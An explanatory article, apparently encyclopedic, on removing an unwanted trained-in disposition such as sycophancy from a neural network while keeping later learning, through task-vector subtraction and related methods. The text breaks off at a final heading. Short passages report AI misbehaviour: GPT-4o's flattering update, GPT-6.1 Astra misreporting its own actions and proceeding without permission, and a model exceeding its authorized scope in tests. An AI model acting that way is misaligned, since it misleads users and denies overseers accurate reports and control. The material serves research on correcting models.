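# Partial reversion of neural network fine-tuning while keeping learned knowledge

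## What it means to undo a change and keep later knowledge

Partial reversion of fine-tuning is an attempt to remove one trained-in tendency from a neural network while keeping what the network learned afterwards. Developers can reliably undo a change by going back to an older saved copy, but this also erases everything the network has learned since. To avoid that loss, researchers have subtracted the unwanted change from the network's weights, averaged old and new copies, detached add-on parts, and restored the old copy and taught it the later material again. Judging any of these methods requires a definition of success, which is not straightforward.

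### Weights, training and checkpoints

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, has billions of them. It takes in text, does arithmetic on it with the weights, and outputs a probability for every possible next word (strictly, word fragment). Training sets the weights automatically. For each example, a training program compares the network's output with a target, works out which direction to change each weight to bring the output a little closer, and adjusts them all slightly. One fact typically depends on a great many weights, and each of those weights also affects many other facts and habits, so nobody can remove a habit such as flattery by deleting one item from the list.

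Language models are trained in stages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the stages the company uses. Training starts from a base model, which has already learned to predict text by training on a huge body of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Fine-tuning generally means any further training of an already trained network on a smaller, chosen set of data, and people often use the word for both of the later stages.

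A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the network's weights at one moment. A *full rollback* replaces the current model with an earlier checkpoint, which removes all the effects of later training. A *memory-preserving rollback* undoes a tendency but keeps what the model has learned since. There is usually no checkpoint to restore in this case, because the model has never had the later knowledge without the tendency.

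### Dispositions and knowledge

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. The standard example is flattery, known technically as sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval, giving answers that look preferable to a human judge but are no better. A sycophantic model praises a weak poem, accepts a wrong sum and encourages a reckless business plan, responding in the same manner though the subjects differ. Caution and hostility are also dispositions.

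Knowledge, for present purposes, means facts and skills: the boiling point of ethanol, the rules of Portuguese spelling, how to call a function in a programming library that came out last month. A question about ethanol has a right answer, and one well-chosen question goes some way towards showing whether the model has it. A disposition only shows up as a statistic over many prompts. The two can also vary independently, at least in how a model behaves. A blunt model and a fawning one can both know the boiling point of ethanol, and a model that adds correctly when left alone may still agree with a user who insists on the wrong total. (Whether the two are as separate inside the weights is another matter, and a much harder one.)

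### Three histories

Whether a full rollback is good enough depends on the order in which the model picked things up.

In the first case, the model acquires the disposition before the knowledge. In January a developer trains a model to be warmer with users, and the warmth turns out to include flattery. From February to June the model learns new medicine, new programming libraries and a new language. In July somebody notices the flattery. The developer still has a clean checkpoint from before the warmth training, but restoring it would lose everything the model has learned since. This is the central case for memory-preserving rollback, and the loss grows with every month that the flattery goes unnoticed.

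If the model had learned medicine first and picked up flattery last, during the warmth training, the developer could remove the flattery by restoring the checkpoint from just before that training. That checkpoint would already contain everything worth keeping.

The hardest case is when the model learned the unwanted behavior and the useful knowledge from the same data. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on thousands of transcripts of a chemistry tutor who explains reactions well and tells every student that they are brilliant. Each training step would move the weights towards both better chemistry and more praise, so no checkpoint would have the chemistry without the praise. The goal is also unclear, because a model that learned the same things without the flattery would have needed different transcripts, and somebody has to decide what those would have contained. The company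 could delete the compliments and train again, but some of the tutor's encouragement is surely part of the explanations ("good, you spotted the double bond, so now..."), and two editors would disagree about what to delete.

### Four models, one of them missing

The disposition-first history is the easiest to make precise. The Greek letter θ (theta) conventionally stands for the whole list of a network's weights, and four such lists matter:

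- θ0 is the old checkpoint, from before the disposition.
- θD is the model after training has put the disposition in.
- θDK is θD after further learning. This is the model that the developer actually has.
- θK is the model that would have learned the same later things without ever acquiring the disposition.

In the January example, θK is the model the developer would have in July if it had skipped the warmth training and done all the rest. It is the *counterfactual target*, the standard for a perfect reversion. A researcher working with a small model can build θK by training θ0 on the later data, then compare other reversion methods against it. The developer of a very large model could do the same if it kept the data and can pay to repeat the later training. Subtracting the January change, θD − θ0, from θDK is easier but generally does not produce θK, because the later training started from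 θD instead of θ0.

The baseline for measuring flattery is a hypothetical model that had the later training but not the warmth training, rather than the saved θ0, because later training can itself change a model's manner. If the material from February to June included a lot of polite customer service, even a model that never had the warmth training would flatter somewhat more in July than it did in January. An edit that forces flattery down to the January level therefore removes too much. Forcing it to zero also removes too much, because a model with no inclination to agree will contradict users who are right.

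Two training runs on the same data in different random orders end with different weights but usually very similar behaviour, so θK isn't quite a single definite list of numbers. Comparing the edited model's behaviour with that of θK is therefore more sensible than comparing their weights.

### Three measurements

An edited model has to pass three checks. Its disposition should be at the same level as that of θK. It should still be able to both recite the later knowledge and use it in a task. And it should do no worse on control tasks, which test abilities that the edit should have left untouched.

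A method can easily pass two of these and fail the third. The numbers below are invented. The later-knowledge test is multiple choice with four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Praises a bad essay | Correct on later material | Correct on arithmetic (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ0, full rollback | 12% | 25% | 80% |
| θDK, no edit | 70% | 85% | 80% |
| θK, the target | 14% | 85% | 81% |
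| Edit A | 15% | 84% | 55% |
| Edit B | 52% | 85% | 80% |

Full rollback removes the flattery and leaves arithmetic intact, but the model goes back to guessing about everything from February onwards. Edit A does well on flattery and later knowledge but badly damages arithmetic, which a test of only the first two would miss. Edit B does no damage but barely reduces the flattery. Averaging the columns hides these differences, which a developer needs to see when choosing between the options. If the first column counts the essays that the model did *not* praise, doing nothing averages 65 and full rollback averages 64, even though doing nothing leaves the flattery in place and full rollback loses the later knowledge.

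Developers usually don't have θK, so they need substitutes for it. θ0 gives a rough target for flattery, and θDK gives the knowledge score to preserve. If the two models' scores on the control tasks agree, either score can serve as the target for those tasks.

Developers sometimes report a model's disposition separately from its ability. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as 98%. It also describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is authorized to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. A mathematics score could not have revealed this difference, although OpenAI both designed the test and reported the results.

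The disposition check is the easiest of the three to pass without undoing the change. A good score may only mean that the test missed the situations where the tendency still appears, or that the tendency is dormant and would return after a little retraining. Relearning tests are meant to detect dormant tendencies.

### What developers do in practice

The best-documented reversal of a disposition in a widely used model is OpenAI's full rollback of an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had wanted to make the default personality more intuitive and admitted that the result was "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a fuller account a few days later, it said the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and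 urged people towards impulsive actions.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. This served as a stopgap because it takes effect quickly and doesn't change the model's weights. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

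The update had bundled several changes, including better use of user feedback, of the model's memory of past conversations, and of fresher data. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The episode is therefore closer to the chemistry tutor than to the January example, because there was no separate stretch of flattery training to reverse. Restoring the old version meant giving up the whole bundle. The update had been out for only a few days, so there can have been little later training to lose, and OpenAI could rework its training after the rollback. The same decision would have been much harder after six months of further training on top of the update.

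The episode also shows what can happen when nobody has written a disposition check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. A few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided a launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. A developer that had tried a targeted edit instead of a rollback would also have lacked a test to show whether the edit had removed the sycophancy.

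In a more recent case, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, which it had planned to release in October. Outlets differ on whether OpenAI cancelled the release or delayed it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports a cancellation, while The Siasat Daily's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model* reports a delay. The complaints about the model are clearer. In internal tests, it gave false accounts of what it had and had not done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools.

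Engadget, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI will use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause, and apply reinforcement learning that rewards correct behaviour. A Russian-language summary, InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), likewise describes further rounds of reinforcement learning on the model's base. OpenAI uses "base" to mean the network before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the reports use the word that way, the plan is to return to a point before most of the model's behavioural training and do that training differently. If they mean GPT-6.1 Astra as it stood, the plan is to train the deceptive model further. The reports don't specify which they mean. They also don't mention any restored checkpoint, arithmetic on the weights, or success in removing the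 behaviour, so the case is evidence only that OpenAI intends to retrain.

Control tasks have to include the good behaviour most similar to the behaviour being removed. In News' *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the company has to find the line between "staying within scope but also avoiding laziness". The persistence that makes a model useful on long jobs is very similar to the pushiness that makes it overstep, so an edit against overstepping could produce a model that gives up at the first obstacle. A developer whose control tasks were all short arithmetic problems would never notice.

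### The question about digital minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether somebody built it from scratch or copied it from a human brain. Someone might edit such a mind's motives, for example to make it more obedient. After a year of making friends, learning a trade and having conversations, the mind might want to undo the edit but keep what it learned and remembers from that year. Restoring last year's copy would remove the obedience, but it would also erase the year, and the mind might well see this as being replaced by a younger self. Most of the available evidence on whether a motive can be removed without erasing later memories comes from fine-tuned language models, because people have tried something similar on them. In those experiments, however, "later knowledge" is usually a stock of facts and skills and seldom anything like a remembered year.

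## Subtracting the weight change that produced a disposition

The simplest attempt at memory-preserving rollback is to calculate how much each weight changed during the training that produced the unwanted disposition, then subtract that change. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) called the change in weights a *task vector*. They found that subtracting a task vector, which they called *negation*, could weaken a behaviour while leaving others mostly unchanged.

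### The arithmetic

To make a task vector, a developer fine-tunes a model on examples of some behaviour, then subtracts the old weights from the new ones, position by position:

τ = θ(after) − θ(before)

To edit a model with weights θ, the developer multiplies τ (the Greek letter tau) by a chosen strength λ (lambda) and subtracts the result:

θ(edited) = θ − λτ

Suppose a network had only three weights, and fine-tuning moved them from 0.50, −1.20 and 0.30 to 0.58, −1.25 and 0.30. The task vector is the change, 0.08, −0.05 and 0. If the model to be edited has weights 0.60, −1.10 and 0.40, subtracting the vector scaled by λ = 0.5 gives 0.56, −1.075 and 0.40. The calculation is the same with billions of weights, and once the vector exists, the edit needs no examples or further training. The edited model must have the same architecture as the fine-tuned one, because otherwise the entries in the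 vector don't correspond to its weights.

At λ = 0 the model is unchanged. Larger values reduce the behaviour more but also disturb weights that other abilities depend on, so researchers usually try a range of values and measure both the behaviour and performance on some control tasks at each one.

### The original update and a substitute for it

Take the January example, in which warmth training brought flattery with it. A developer who kept the checkpoints from just before and just after that training has the exact update, θD − θ0. If the model has learned nothing since, subtracting the update at full strength gives

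θD − (θD − θ0) = θ0

If fine-tuning has made a model flatter its users, subtracting the resulting weight change immediately afterward is certain to remove the flattery, because it restores the earlier weights exactly. Reloading a saved copy of those weights would be easier. Subtraction is useful only once the model has learned other things that reloading would erase. But that later training has also changed the weights, so subtraction no longer restores the earlier model and is not guaranteed to remove the flattery.

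Computers also round numbers, so subtracting a vector and adding it back may not restore the weights exactly. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, tested this on a robot controller. With 32-bit numbers, every weight returned to its original value. In the 16-bit format the controller runs in, about 8.5% of the weights ended up different, by at most 0.001.

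A developer without the two checkpoints can instead make a vector by training a copy of the model to flatter and measuring how its weights changed, then subtract that vector from the original model's weights. This also works for behaviour that the model learned in its first, general training, where no single update caused it. But the copy may learn to flatter by changing different weights from the ones that changed in January, and it will also learn whatever else the flattering examples share, such as length or subject matter. Subtracting the vector also moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction from the copy's training, to values that no training run has produced. The developer can't predict from the algebra how the model will behave with those weights, so it has to be tested.

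All the experiments below use manufactured vectors, so they are evidence about how cleanly subtracting a behaviour's vector removes that behaviour, and only indirect evidence about reversing an actual update.

### Image recognition and toxic text

Ilharco and colleagues first tried negation on CLIP, a family of models that match images with written labels. They fine-tuned copies on eight tasks, including recognising car models, traffic signs, satellite photographs and handwritten digits, and subtracted each resulting vector from the original CLIP's weights. Their control task was ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday things. In the largest model they tested, ViT-L/14, average accuracy on the target tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

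A random vector of the same size reduced target accuracy only to 60.9%, so the effect came from the direction of the edit. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse at the task, cut target accuracy to 3.9%, but it also cut ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%, and to below 1% in two smaller versions of CLIP.

The small ImageNet loss is partly a result of how the researchers chose λ. They tried strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the largest one at which the model retained at least 95% of its ImageNet accuracy. The experiment therefore measured how much accuracy on the target task could be removed within that limit, which varied widely by task. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, but accuracy on scenes such as churches and towers fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%.

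Their experiment on toxic text is closer to removing a disposition. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on online comments with high toxicity scores, producing a copy whose outputs were toxic 57% of the time. Subtracting that copy's vector from the original GPT-2 cut toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% of a thousand samples. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 16.4 to 16.9 on Wikipedia articles, and the researchers again allowed a rise of at most 0.5. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on non-toxic comments did worse on both measures, with 1.8% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2. Gradient ascent eliminated toxic outputs but raised perplexity above ten billion, so the model no longer wrote anything usable.

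GPT-2 was rarely toxic before the edit, but developers will mostly want to remove a behaviour that is already strong. On the image tasks, negation removed the most where fine-tuning had taught the copy the most, so Ilharco and colleagues list it as a limitation that negation is harder when a model already shows the behaviour strongly. They suspect that the copy then learns little, so its vector gives no clear direction. For example, a model that praises 70% of bad essays has little left to learn from further training on flattery. A developer who still has θ0 could avoid this by training the flattering copy from there. Ilharco and colleagues also suggest running gradient ascent on a copy and then moving the original only part of the way towards the damaged copy. On CLIP this gave a better trade-off between target and control accuracy than negation did.

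### Carrying an edit from one model to another

In ordinary subtraction, a vector works with only one architecture, so a company that redesigned its model would have to remake all its vectors. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (Park and Cho, October 2026) avoids this by transferring the effect of the fine-tuning rather than the weights.

Their method works on models that, like CLIP, compare images with text. They give a model a set of unlabelled images and a list of class names, and record how strongly it associates each image with each name before and after fine-tuning. The changes form a table with one row per image and one column per name. The table has the same shape whatever the model's internal design, so a table made from one model can be used on another. To remove the task from a second model, they reverse the signs in the table, multiply it by λ, and calculate the adjustment to the second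 model's last layer that comes closest to producing those reversed changes.

They tested 240 combinations of source model, target model and task. At λ = 1, average accuracy on the removed task fell by 35.2 points, from 61.0% to 25.8%. Accuracy also fell by 4.5 points on CIFAR-100, a control set of small photographs, and by 6.7 points on ImageNet. At λ = 0.5, the drops were 23.0 points on the removed task, 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet. Half strength therefore achieved about two thirds of the removal with about a quarter of the damage. Beyond λ = 1, accuracy on the controls fell as fast as accuracy on the target task, so the edit was making the model worse overall.

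Park and Cho also compared their method with plain weight subtraction, using the same model as source and target. At λ = 1, plain subtraction removed 30.1 points and lowered the CIFAR-100 score by 13.4, while their method removed 36.3 and lowered it by 2.7. On ImageNet, however, plain subtraction lowered the score by about 1.6 points, compared with 4.2 for their method. A developer who had tested only one of these two control sets would have been misled about which method did less damage.

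The method needs a model that compares text with images or sounds. Park and Cho say this requirement excludes models with only one kind of input, so the method as it stands can't transfer an edit against flattery from one text-only chatbot to another.

### Personality vectors

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, applied task vectors to dispositions, using the Big Five personality traits that are standard in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They fine-tuned ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on 10,000 dialogues each, with one copy for the high end of each trait and one for the low end. Subtracting the original Llama's weights from each copy's gave ten personality vectors. To measure a model's traits, they interviewed it with a 44-item questionnaire and used a GPT model to score the answers from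 1 to 5.

Adding these vectors to the original model works well. The trait score rose or fell with the strength of the added vector (the correlation was above 0.9), and agreeableness could be set anywhere from 1.1 to 4.9. Strengths above 1 exaggerated the trait beyond anything in the fine-tuned copy, and the model still followed instructions about as well as before. The vectors also worked on versions of Llama with other training. A version that played Beethoven scored 2.4 on extraversion, and 3.9 after Sun and colleagues added the high-extraversion vector. (To get this, they applied the Beethoven training at only 60% strength and the personality vector at 140%.)

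Rollback requires subtraction, and here the results are much worse. Sun and colleagues subtracted each vector at full strength from the original Llama, expecting to produce the opposite trait. The scores were:

| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Minus the high-trait vector | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
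| Minus the low-trait vector | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

Subtracting a high-trait vector lowered the score every time, as intended. Subtracting a low-trait vector also lowered it, although Sun and colleagues write that it raised the score. All five scores in the bottom row of their table are below the original model's. The vectors do carry some information about direction, because subtracting the low-trait vector always left a higher score than subtracting the high-trait one.

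The interview answers may explain this. After subtraction, they included disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", which give a rater little sign of any trait, neurotic or agreeable. The scores therefore probably fell partly because the model had become worse at conversation. Someone who had tried only the high-trait vectors could have mistaken this damage for a successful reduction in the trait.

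Sun and colleagues attribute the problem to overlap between the vectors. Cosine similarity measures this overlap, and is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Ilharco and colleagues had found values close to 0 for most pairs of unrelated tasks, and suggested that this was why their vectors interfered so little when added together. The personality vectors had similarities above 0.3. All ten copies had trained on expressive, personal dialogue, so each vector contained a general ability to talk like a person as well as its own trait, and subtraction removed both. The overlap also caused problems when vectors were added. When Sun and colleagues added five at once, the correlation between strength and score fell to about 0.58, and DARE, a merging technique that randomly drops parts of each vector, raised it only to about 0.65.

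### Removing skills from a robot

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published a detailed audit of the unintended damage caused by subtracting a weight change. They studied robot controllers that take in camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. A robot's skill isn't a disposition, but testing robots can reveal damage that a quiz might miss, because each movement changes what the camera sees next, so a small error early in a task can ruin the whole attempt. The researchers judged every edit by having a simulated robot attempt the tasks from start to finish.

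Their main controller had learned ten tabletop tasks, such as opening a drawer and putting a bowl on a stove. For each task, they trained a specialist from a shared starting model, took the difference in weights between the two as the task vector, and subtracted that vector from the ten-task controller. After each subtraction, they ran all ten tasks twenty times each.

At λ = 1 the ten skills split five, three and two:

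- For five skills, subtraction did roughly what it should. Success at the target task fell to 15% or less, and the other nine tasks kept an average of 57.8% of their original success rates.
- Three skills resisted. Two still succeeded every time and the third succeeded in 30% of attempts.
- For two skills, the target fell to zero and so did all nine other tasks.

Greater strength eventually suppressed the three resistant skills too, but by λ = 1.5 the robot failed at everything.

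The researchers then took the five skills they had been able to remove reasonably cleanly, chose an edit strength for each, and tested the edits from starting positions they hadn't used to choose it. None of the five removed skills succeeded in any of its twenty attempts. The edits also damaged the other skills, which kept 52% of their original success on average, ranging from 78% for the best edit to 4% for the worst. Four of the five edits reduced the success rate of at least one unrelated skill to zero. The gentlest edit, which removed the drawer skill, still cut one skill's success rate to 35%, from at least 85%.

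The 4% case came from requiring complete removal. At λ = 1, subtracting the vector for putting cream cheese in a bowl left that skill at 15% and the others at about 64% of normal. The researchers' rule required a target score of zero. Reaching it took λ = 1.25, which nearly eliminated the other skills too.

The effect of subtraction also varied by chance between training runs. Wang and colleagues trained the drawer specialist three times, changing only the order of the data. At λ = 1, one of the resulting vectors left the drawer skill at 0%, another at 5% and the third at 70%. If a developer's subtraction fails, the cause may just be chance variation in the vector.

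Removing several skills at once worked very badly. Subtracting two vectors, at strengths reduced to keep the total change about the same size, cut the remaining skills to an average success rate of 10%. Subtracting three or more cut every skill to zero. Subtracting the vectors one after another didn't help, and neither did making them orthogonal. This could be a problem for dispositions, because a word like "flattery" may cover several habits (praising bad work, giving way in arguments, avoiding corrections), and a developer might want a vector for each.

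The robot vectors were already almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.011, so the overlap that Sun and colleagues blamed can't fully explain the damage. Wang and colleagues compared four sets of tasks with nearly identical average similarities and found that success on the other skills ranged from 5.8% to 61.7%, although edits that failed to remove their target inflated the top figure. The damage was severe in a set where every task used the same movement, picking something up and placing it in a basket. The researchers hypothesise that shared behaviour explains the difference.

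For the drawer skill, they also retrained the controller from scratch with that one task left out. This is the nearest thing in any of these experiments to θK, the counterfactual target. They compared it with subtraction and with three methods based on gradient ascent, two of which also train on examples of the skills to keep:

| Method | Drawer skill | Average of other nine | Worst of other nine | Needed at the time of removal |
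|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 93.3% | 85% | nothing |
| Subtraction | 0% | 73.9% | 35% | the ready-made vector |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0.0% | 0% | drawer examples, training |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 66.1% | 0% | examples of both kinds, training |
| Gradient-Difference | 0% | 88.3% | 35% | examples of both kinds, training |
| Retraining without the drawer task | 0% | 95.6% | 85% | a full retraining |

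Subtraction falls well short of retraining, and Gradient-Difference comes closer. But subtraction needs less computation, since the edit takes less than a second on an ordinary processor once the vector exists. The comparison covers one skill and one training run of each method.

Subtraction probably left most of the drawer skill in the weights but stopped the robot from using it, an interpretation Wang and colleagues call masking. The edited robot failed under three rewordings of the instruction, so subtraction had done more than disconnect one phrase. But after 250 steps of retraining on the drawer task, the edited controller succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, while a base model that had never seen the task still succeeded in none. Even before retraining, the edited controller's internal activity on the task was close to the unedited controller's, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 means identical.

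That is the most likely reading, but it rests on one skill and one run, and the comparison may exaggerate the effect. If the base model also lacked the other nine skills, some of the edited controller's head start could have come from its general knowledge of the table. Comparing it with the controller retrained without the drawer task would have been fairer.

### Splitting a vector before subtracting it

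If a manufactured vector contains more than the behaviour it is meant to capture, an obvious fix is to remove the extra material before subtracting the vector. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares the unwanted vector with vectors from unrelated fine-tuning and removes what they share, which is presumably general. The part found only in the unwanted vector is presumably the behaviour itself.

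The calculation runs layer by layer. Within a layer, a task vector is a grid of numbers that can change the layer's output only along certain directions.

1. Find those directions for the unwanted vector and for each comparison vector, using singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a grid of numbers into independent directions.
2. Look for directions that all the vectors have in common. The test projects a direction onto each vector's own set in turn, which keeps the part that fits and discards the rest. Damirchi and colleagues count a direction as shared if it comes through all the projections with a factor above 0.85, where 1 would mean no loss at all.
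3. Take the part of the unwanted vector that lies along the shared directions and remove it from the vector. What remains is the unique part.
4. Subtract only the unique part from the model: θ(edited) = θ − λτ(unique).

They tested this on toxic text from LLaMA-2-7B. They made toxic vectors by fine-tuning the model on two collections of toxic material, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and compared them with seven other fine-tuned versions, including ones trained on physics and on Roman history. On the ToxiGen test, plain subtraction reduced toxicity only from 79.1% to 73.1%, while subtracting only the unique part reduced it to 32.1%. On RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity fell from 51.4% to 17.3% with plain subtraction and to 5.9% with the unique part.

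Subtracting only the unique part also did less damage to general abilities. The original model averaged 35.9% on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. Plain subtraction lowered this to 31.5%, while subtracting only the unique part lowered it to 34.2% or 34.7%, depending on which toxic vector the researchers used. Damirchi and colleagues think the shared part limits plain subtraction, because subtracting it harms general abilities before the toxicity has gone. The "47% toxicity reduction" in their abstract matches the drop in percentage points on ToxiGen, which is about 59% of the original toxicity. A rival method called Model Surgery, which finds and edits the rows of weights linked to toxicity, did about as well overall, with 39.9% on ToxiGen, 5.2% on RealToxicityPrompts and 34.9% on the general tests.

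Sun and colleagues' personality vectors seem well suited to splitting because they all include learning to talk like a person, but the only disposition Damirchi and colleagues tested was toxicity. The result would depend heavily on the comparison vectors. In the toxicity experiment, general abilities held up best when the researchers used all the comparison vectors and worst when they used only two. Removing flattery this way would pose another problem, because many chat models flatter a little. If all the comparison models did, the calculation would count some of the flattery as shared and leave it in place. The developer would need comparison models that converse well and readily correct people.

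## Subtracting a change after the model has gone on learning

In the January example, a developer who kept the exact update, θD − θ0, can subtract it from the July model, θDK. But the result generally isn't the counterfactual target, θK. Some algebra shows why and suggests a correction.

### Two descriptions of one edit

Subtracting the January change from the current model gives

θDK − (θD − θ0) = θ0 + (θDK − θD)

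The left side is the July model minus the flattery update. The right side is the old clean checkpoint plus all weight changes from February to June. Both sides give the same weights, so "removing the flattery" and "moving the new knowledge onto the clean checkpoint" are the same method, and evidence about one applies to the other.

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested the right-hand version, which they call backporting, in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They took five checkpoints from the general training of OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, and fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 maths examples. Then they added the weight change from one checkpoint's fine-tuning to another checkpoint and scored the result on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

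The fourth and fifth checkpoints came from the same stage of general training, 6,000 steps apart. The fourth scored 64.5% before any fine-tuning. Adding the fifth's maths learning raised that to 72.9%, about three quarters of the gain from fine-tuning the fourth directly, which gave 75.7%. The third checkpoint came from the end of the previous stage and scored 24.4% before any fine-tuning. Adding the fourth's maths learning lowered that slightly to 22.6%, while direct fine-tuning raised it to 60.4%.

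Lin and colleagues conclude that the transfer works best between checkpoints whose weights are close together. They also find that weaker models benefit less from a transferred change. Since the third checkpoint was much weaker than the fourth, it's hard to know how much of the failure was due to the distance between their weights. Warmth training probably changes a model's weights less than a whole stage of general training does, which would make the January case more like the successful pair. But these experiments measured only how much of the later learning survived. They didn't involve removing a disposition, so they can't show how much of one would remain.

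### Why the subtraction misses its target

Let T stand for the whole of the later training, treated as a function. It takes the weights at the end of January and returns the weights in July, with the data, their order and every random choice held fixed. If τD = θD − θ0 is the disposition's task vector, then

θK = T(θ0)

θDK = T(θ0 + τD)

The two models had the same later training from different starting points. For a small difference in starting point, a Taylor expansion (the standard way of approximating a function near a known point) gives

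θDK = θK + DT(θ0)τD + second-order terms

DT(θ0) is the Jacobian of the later training, a table with one row and one column for every weight. Each entry shows how much one weight's final value would shift if another weight had started slightly higher. Multiplying τD by this table gives the form the January change has taken by July. The second-order terms grow with the square of τD's size, so they matter little if the disposition changed the weights only slightly.

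Plain subtraction removes τD, the change as it was in January. The July model contains DT(θ0)τD. Unless later training happened to carry the change through unaltered, subtraction leaves an error of

DT(θ0)τD − τD

plus the second-order terms.

A network with two weights can show this. Suppose θ0 is (0, 0) and the flattery training adds 1 to each weight, so τD and θD are both (1, 1). The network does best on the later material when its first weight is 4. The later training moves that weight three quarters of the way from 1 to 4 and leaves the second weight unchanged.

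- Starting from θ0, the first weight goes from 0 to 3, so θK = (3, 0).
- Starting from θD, it goes from 1 to 3.25, so θDK = (3.25, 1).

The difference between the two July models is (0.25, 1). Later training has shrunk the disposition's first coordinate to a quarter of its size and left the second unchanged. Subtracting the full (1, 1) from θDK gives (2.25, 0). The second weight matches θK, but the first is 0.75 too low because the edit subtracted 1 when only 0.25 of the change remained.

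Reducing the strength of the edit helps only a little. The best value of λ is 0.625, which gives (2.625, 0.375). This is still 0.53 away from θK, compared with 1.03 with no edit, because the edit subtracts too much from one weight and too little from the other. No λ can fix both weights, because the remaining change no longer points in the same direction as the vector the developer subtracts.

The right-hand description of the edit, which adds the later learning to θ0, shows the same error. The later training moved the first weight by 2.25, from 1 to 3.25, but it would have moved the weight by 3 if it had started from the clean checkpoint. The flattery training had already taught the model some of what it needed to learn, so adding the observed change to θ0 adds too little.

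### How much later training alters a change

For one small step of ordinary gradient descent, it is possible to write DT down. The step subtracts the slope of the error on the new material, multiplied by a learning rate η, and

DT = I − ηH

Here I leaves a vector unchanged, and H is the curvature, or how quickly that slope changes as the weights move. A disposition therefore stays the same along directions where changing the weights doesn't affect the loss on the new material, and shrinks along directions where training on that material moves the weights towards particular values. It grows where the curvature is negative.

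The loss from one step is η times H times τD, a product of two small quantities. This fits the analysis in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026), in which the order of two small updates makes no difference to a first approximation. Plain subtraction should therefore be almost right after one brief lesson on top of the flattery, but the error can build up over five months of lessons.

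Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, calculated the whole table for a small network with 4,810 weights that recognises handwritten digits. Along about 3,000 independent directions, training left a small change to the starting weights almost unchanged. It magnified the change along roughly 500 directions and partly cancelled it along about 750. Changes along the preserved directions had virtually no effect on the network's answers about digits, though they did affect its answers on very different images, such as random noise.

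If large models behave like this tiny network, a disposition that the later material never exercises could stay mostly unchanged, and plain subtraction would work well. A disposition that shows up in every later example would probably change. For example, five months of training on encyclopedia articles might barely affect a habit of flattering users, while five months of tutoring transcripts would keep changing it. However, the tiny network was trained from random weights, and fine-tuning a large model could have different effects.

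The angles between task vectors don't show whether later training has removed an earlier change. *ACLArena* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model, by reinforcement learning on one subject after another, starting with maths. The total weight change after maths had a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with the totals after later stages, and the paper concludes that those stages had "almost entirely rotated away" the maths direction. But each stage's own change was almost exactly at right angles to the others, with similarities of at most 0.004. If the later changes combined were about twelve times as long as the maths change, the cosine would be 0.08 even if the maths change were still there in full. Finding out what later training did to a change requires comparing the model with one that never had the change, which a comparison of successive checkpoints doesn't do.

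### A case where plain subtraction held up

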